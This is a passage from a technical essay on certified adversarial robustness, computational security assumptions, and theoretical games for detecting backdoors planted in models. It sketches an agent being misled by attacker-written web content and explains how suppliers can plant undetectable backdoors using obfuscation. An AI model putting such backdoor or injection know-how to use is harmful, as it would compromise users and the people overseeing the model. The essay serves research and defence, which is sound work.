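On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues correctly classified and certified 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5. Spread evenly over an image's 150,528 pixel values, a perturbation of that length changes each value by about a third of one step on the scale from 0 to 255. Garg and colleagues likewise object that, with certificates in general, larger perturbations can still fool the classifier while the image looks the same to a person.

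One proposal is to develop certificates that cover only computationally bounded attackers, which might give better bounds for existing classifiers. This would be hard for an ordinary image network because the proof would have to convert any successful attack into a solution to a specific hard problem, and the network wasn't designed around one. If the certified risk were well below the network's true robust risk, the theorem on gaps between attackers implies that the network would also be a source of hard NP problems.

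Testing gives a much weaker guarantee. If a thousand independent attempts by one team all fail, we can be 95% confident that the team's success rate is below 0.3%, but that bound doesn't apply to another team with a better method.

Tests can, however, refute a guarantee if an attacker wins the game too often, which is why Garg and colleagues call computational robustness falsifiable. Suppose a supplier claims that $p$ is 1%, but an attacker can actually win 5% of the time. The attacker would then win about 25 of 500 games. If $p$ were 1%, the chance of 25 or more wins would be below one in a billion. By contrast, the claim that no successful perturbation exists could be false because of a perturbation that nobody will ever find.

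### Why polynomial-time theorems give no numbers

Most theorems in this field establish only that an efficient attacker's advantage is negligible for large enough input size $n$. For example, $2^{-n/1000}$ is negligible, but it equals 1/2 at $n=1{,}000$.

The guarantee can also be too weak because the proof runs the attacker many times. Suppose it solves the hard problem by running the attacker $n^4$ times. For $n=1{,}024$ that is $2^{40}$ runs, so an attacker that uses $2^{80}$ operations gives an algorithm that uses $2^{120}$. That algorithm would be a breakthrough if the best known one takes $2^{128}$ operations, but if the best known one takes $2^{100}$, the theorem doesn't rule the attacker out. The signature proof avoids this increase because it runs the attacker only once.

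Asymptotic attacks are equally hard to put into practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version of OpenAI's algorithm for logical formulas that achieves the main theorem's running time differs from exhaustive search only for formulas with at least $2^{131071}$ variables or clauses. No computer can store a formula that large.

The quantum attack on structured lattices has a similar gap. Its advantage appears as the degree of a certain polynomial ring grows, but the standardised schemes use fixed degrees of 256, 512 or 1,024, according to Ryan (2026) in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*. CIRG adds that two of the standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, keep the degree at 256 and reach higher security levels by using more components. The theorem therefore doesn't describe how these two schemes scale.

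A numerical security estimate for a deployed system has to be based on how much computation the best known attacks need at the actual key size, plus a margin for better attacks. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, recommends choosing key sizes that can withstand the improvements AI will bring to codebreaking.

### Unsigned inputs, leaked weights and unclear budgets

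Most natural inputs aren't signed before an attacker can change them. The guarantee can still apply inside a system, for example between a car's camera and its classifier, or between two programs in the same organisation. There the classifier can know the sender's public key in advance, so attackers can't produce valid signatures for their own inputs. But a signature would protect any program on such a link, whether or not it uses machine learning.

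A limit on queries does little once an attacker has the model's weights. A service might allow 1,000 queries per user, but an attacker who has a copy of the model and can perform $2^{60}$ operations can evaluate it about a million times if each evaluation takes $2^{40}$ operations. Keeping the weights secret also offers limited protection if a transferable attack exists. The best response is to assume, as cipher designers do, that the attacker knows everything except a short key. The signature-based classifiers already meet this standard.

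A perturbation budget is harder to define for text, because changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning while rewriting every word can preserve it. Garg and colleagues mention attackers who can change only a certain part of an input, which suits language models better. For example, an attacker might be able to write anything, up to 1,000 tokens, on one web page that an agent reads. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{5000}$ possible pages, too many to certify safety by checking each one.

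The game also needs a precise rule for when the attacker wins. For example, the attacker could win if the agent sends money to an account that its user never approved, which is easy to check. Whether the agent gave harmful advice is not easy to check, and assumptions about the attacker's computing power don't make it easier.

Finally, attackers' computing power grows. If it doubles every year from $2^{80}$ operations, it takes 48 years to reach $2^{128}$, and every extra bit of security adds a year. A better algorithm could remove the whole margin at once. Nolan (2026) reports in *‘This isn’t over’* that Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, expects AI to make it much easier to solve some problems that mathematicians had thought difficult. The guarantee still covers an attacker who uses AI, because it limits only the number of operations, whatever the method.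 If an AI system finds a fast way to forge signatures, the estimate of $\varphi$ was wrong.

An attack on a classifier has to work before the classifier answers, so a breakthrough in 2040 would not change a decision made in 2026. Encryption lacks this advantage because adversaries already collect encrypted data to decrypt later, as the US National Security Agency (NSA) warns in an advisory that Tsai (2026) quotes in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*. But an image classifier has no key to lengthen, so if its safety depends on how hard it is to search for perturbations of photographs, its designer can't easily make the search harder as attackers improve.

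### A backdoor game with a random trigger

The guarantees above assume that the attacker changes the input and leaves the classifier alone. Someone who supplies or modifies a model could also plant a *backdoor*, which makes it behave differently on inputs that contain a secret trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study when a defender can recognise the trigger as it arrives. They place no limit on the distance between inputs. Instead, the altered model must agree with the original almost everywhere:

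1. The attacker chooses a distribution $D$ of inputs and a function $f$ from a known class.
2. Chance selects a trigger $x^*$ from $D$.
3. The attacker chooses another function $f^*$ from the class that differs from $f$ at $x^*$ but on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a fresh random input or $f^*$ with $x^*$, each with probability 1/2, and has to say which.

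The defender sees the full description of the function and can draw random examples from $D$, but has no clean copy for comparison. The attacker knows the defender's method.

It is essential that the attacker chooses $f$ before seeing the trigger $x^*$. Consider the functions that output 1 at exactly one $n$-bit string, with uniform inputs. If the attacker could see $x^*$ first, it could let $f$ output 1 only at $x^*$ and let $f^*$ output 1 only at some other random string. Whether it received $f$ or $f^*$, the defender would almost always see a function with a single 1 in a random place and an unrelated input with output 0, so it could only guess. In the actual game, $f$ almost always outputs 0 at the trigger, so the attacker has to make $f^*$ output 1 there. The defender can then reject every input with output 1, because a clean function almost never outputs 1 on a random input.

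This is a substantial restriction, because real attackers usually choose their own triggers. Christiano and colleagues point out that defence is impossible without a rule like it, because the original function and the altered one would play symmetrical roles.

### Defence when computing time is free

With unlimited computing time, the VC dimension $d$ of the class determines how well a defender can do. Christiano and colleagues proved that the highest possible probability of winning is

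$$\max\Big(\tfrac12,\;1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\Big),$$

where $\Theta$ hides constant factors. The defence is therefore reliable exactly when $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d$.

The defender tries to predict what the clean function would output at the given input and rejects the input if the actual output differs. A method by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth predicts the label of a random input from $m-1$ labelled examples with an error of at most $d/m$. The defender repeats this with many independent samples and takes a majority vote.

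For $d=100$ and $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$, let $m=250{,}000$:

- **If the function is clean,** each prediction is wrong with probability at most 0.04%, so the majority is wrong with probability at most 0.08%.
- **If the function has a backdoor,** a sample contains an input on which $f$ and $f^*$ differ with probability at most 25%. Otherwise its labels are the same as those of $f$. For all but 0.32% of triggers, the predictor would then be wrong with probability at most 1/8. Each vote is therefore wrong with probability at most 3/8, and the majority of a thousand votes is almost certainly right.

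The defender wins about 99.8% of the time. A larger $m$ would make the predictor more accurate, but too many samples would then contain altered labels.

In its best strategy, the attacker picks $d$ points that the class shatters and labels them at random. It gives all but one of them probability $\varepsilon$ each and puts the remaining probability on the last one. If the trigger is one of the rare points, the attacker reverses its label. The new labelling is also random, so the defender can only guess. In the example, the trigger is a rare point with probability about $10^{-4}$, so no defender can win more than about 99.995% of the time.

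Without computational limits, defence is possible under much the same condition as PAC learning, and the predictor that achieves it is itself a learner.

### Defence in polynomial time

If the defender has to run in polynomial time, defence can be easier than learning. Christiano and colleagues used a similar voting argument to prove that every efficiently PAC learnable class is efficiently defendable, and they showed that the converse fails. For example, no efficient algorithm can learn a typical family of pseudorandom functions, but the family is efficiently defendable because any two of its functions disagree on about half of all inputs, which leaves the attacker no valid $f^*$ to choose.

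Decision trees are a more natural example. Each tree tests one bit at a time and outputs the label at the leaf it reaches. For uniform inputs and trees of polynomial size, Christiano and colleagues found a defence that takes no longer than evaluating the tree once. A calculation with path lengths shows why.

Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and $\varepsilon=10^{-12}$. A random input follows a path that tests 20 or more different bits with probability at most $1{,}000\cdot2^{-20}$, or about 0.1%. Suppose the trigger's path tests $a$ different bits in the clean tree and $b$ in the altered one. Every input that matches the trigger on all these bits reaches the same two leaves, so the trees disagree on at least a $2^{-(a+b)}$ fraction of inputs. That fraction is at most $\varepsilon$, so $a+b\ge40$. Almost always $a\le19$, and then $b\ge21$. The defender can therefore reject any input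 whose path tests 20 or more different bits, without learning anything about the clean tree.

Under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for arbitrary polynomial-size circuits. The proof uses *indistinguishability obfuscation*, a way of rewriting programs so that no efficient algorithm can tell which of two original programs a rewritten one came from, provided the two have the same length and give the same output on every input.

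The clean function in the proof is an obfuscated pseudorandom function with one output bit. The altered function gives the wrong bit only at the trigger. A special key can compute the pseudorandom function at every input except the trigger, and it reveals nothing useful about the missing bit. An obfuscated program that contains this key and stores the correct bit separately looks just like the clean function, because the outputs are the same. Without the full key, the correct bit and its opposite both look random, so no efficient defender can notice that the stored bit is wrong. The same step appeared in the noisy-code tasks, where every bit of a random string was flipped.

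Neural networks can simulate any circuit, so under these assumptions no efficient defence works for all networks. But a network produced by ordinary training may be much easier to defend than an obfuscated program.

This game concerns one input at a time. Inspecting the model in advance is even harder. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in 2022, under cryptographic assumptions, that an untrustworthy supplier can plant flaws that no efficient inspection can detect, so a model that passes inspection may be less robust than it appears.

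### The cryptographic assumptions in December 2026

Guarantees of this kind hold only if their assumptions do, and several of those assumptions came into doubt in late 2026. On 2 December, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", as Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds*. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said that the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute. Both companies plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

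**Factoring.** Neither the companies' statement nor NIST's names an algorithm, according to Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. The advice to hurry suggests RSA or elliptic curves, since these are the main systems that post-quantum cryptography replaces. Prince, whose company the government or the labs had briefed, wrote in a post that Tsai quotes that people should assume anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected. His advice about what to replace goes further than SMBlog's inference that factoring is still hard, but it doesn't establish that anyone can factor large numbers. Soghoian understands that the experts who know the details have to keep them secret, so the lack of a published attack is weaker evidence than usual that none exists.

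An efficient factoring algorithm would make the Blum–Blum–Shub task learnable, but it would not affect the pseudorandom-function task if that task's function is based on a problem other than factoring.

The backdoor result for circuits relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, and the best-known constructions of it combine special elliptic curves with a variant of LPN. If those curves turned out to be weak, the proof would lose its main support, but this would not provide a defence against backdoors.

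**LWE.** The published lattice results are separate from the undisclosed weaknesses. CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack on structured lattices soon, but nothing in the results weakens the unstructured problem behind the lattice-trapdoor task. Goldwasser agrees. She co-founded a company that sells homomorphic encryption, so she has a commercial interest, but CIRG's cryptographers reached the same conclusion.

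Neither CIRG's assessment nor the companies' joint statement mentions LPN. The omission is not evidence that LPN is safe, because the companies have withheld their methods and CIRG assessed only lattices. The codes with planted parity checks need LPN to be hard at low noise rates, where its theoretical support was already weaker than LWE's.

**Signatures.** *AI, Crypto, and Quantum Computers* (2026), a forum post, reports that Anthropic's researchers found weaknesses in HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, several months before the lattice results. Ryan concludes that the lattice results do not break the standardised schemes ML-DSA and FN-DSA at the sizes in use, but that researchers should reassess how strong these schemes are.

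The theorem of Garg and colleagues doesn't depend on any particular signature scheme, because signatures exist whenever one-way functions do, but a guarantee with numbers does. One based on HAWK, for example, would now need a new estimate of $\varphi$. CIRG recommends designing systems so that users can quickly replace one scheme with another, and a classifier that checks signatures should allow this too.

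The theorem's very short signatures depend on some one-way functions being exponentially hard to invert. This assumption is close to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which both OpenAI and Anthropic have refuted. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm that solves formulas with $n$ variables in time $2^{o(n)}$, and the proof assistant Lean has checked the result. Inverting a function computed by a circuit of $s$ gates amounts to solving a formula with about $s$ variables, so the algorithm needs $2^{o(s)}$ steps. If $s$ is proportional to the input length $n$, this rules out hardness of $2^{cn}$ for any constant $c>0$. But short signatures need only hardness of $2^{n^c}$ for some $c>0$, which a running time of $2^{o(n)}$ does not by itself contradict.
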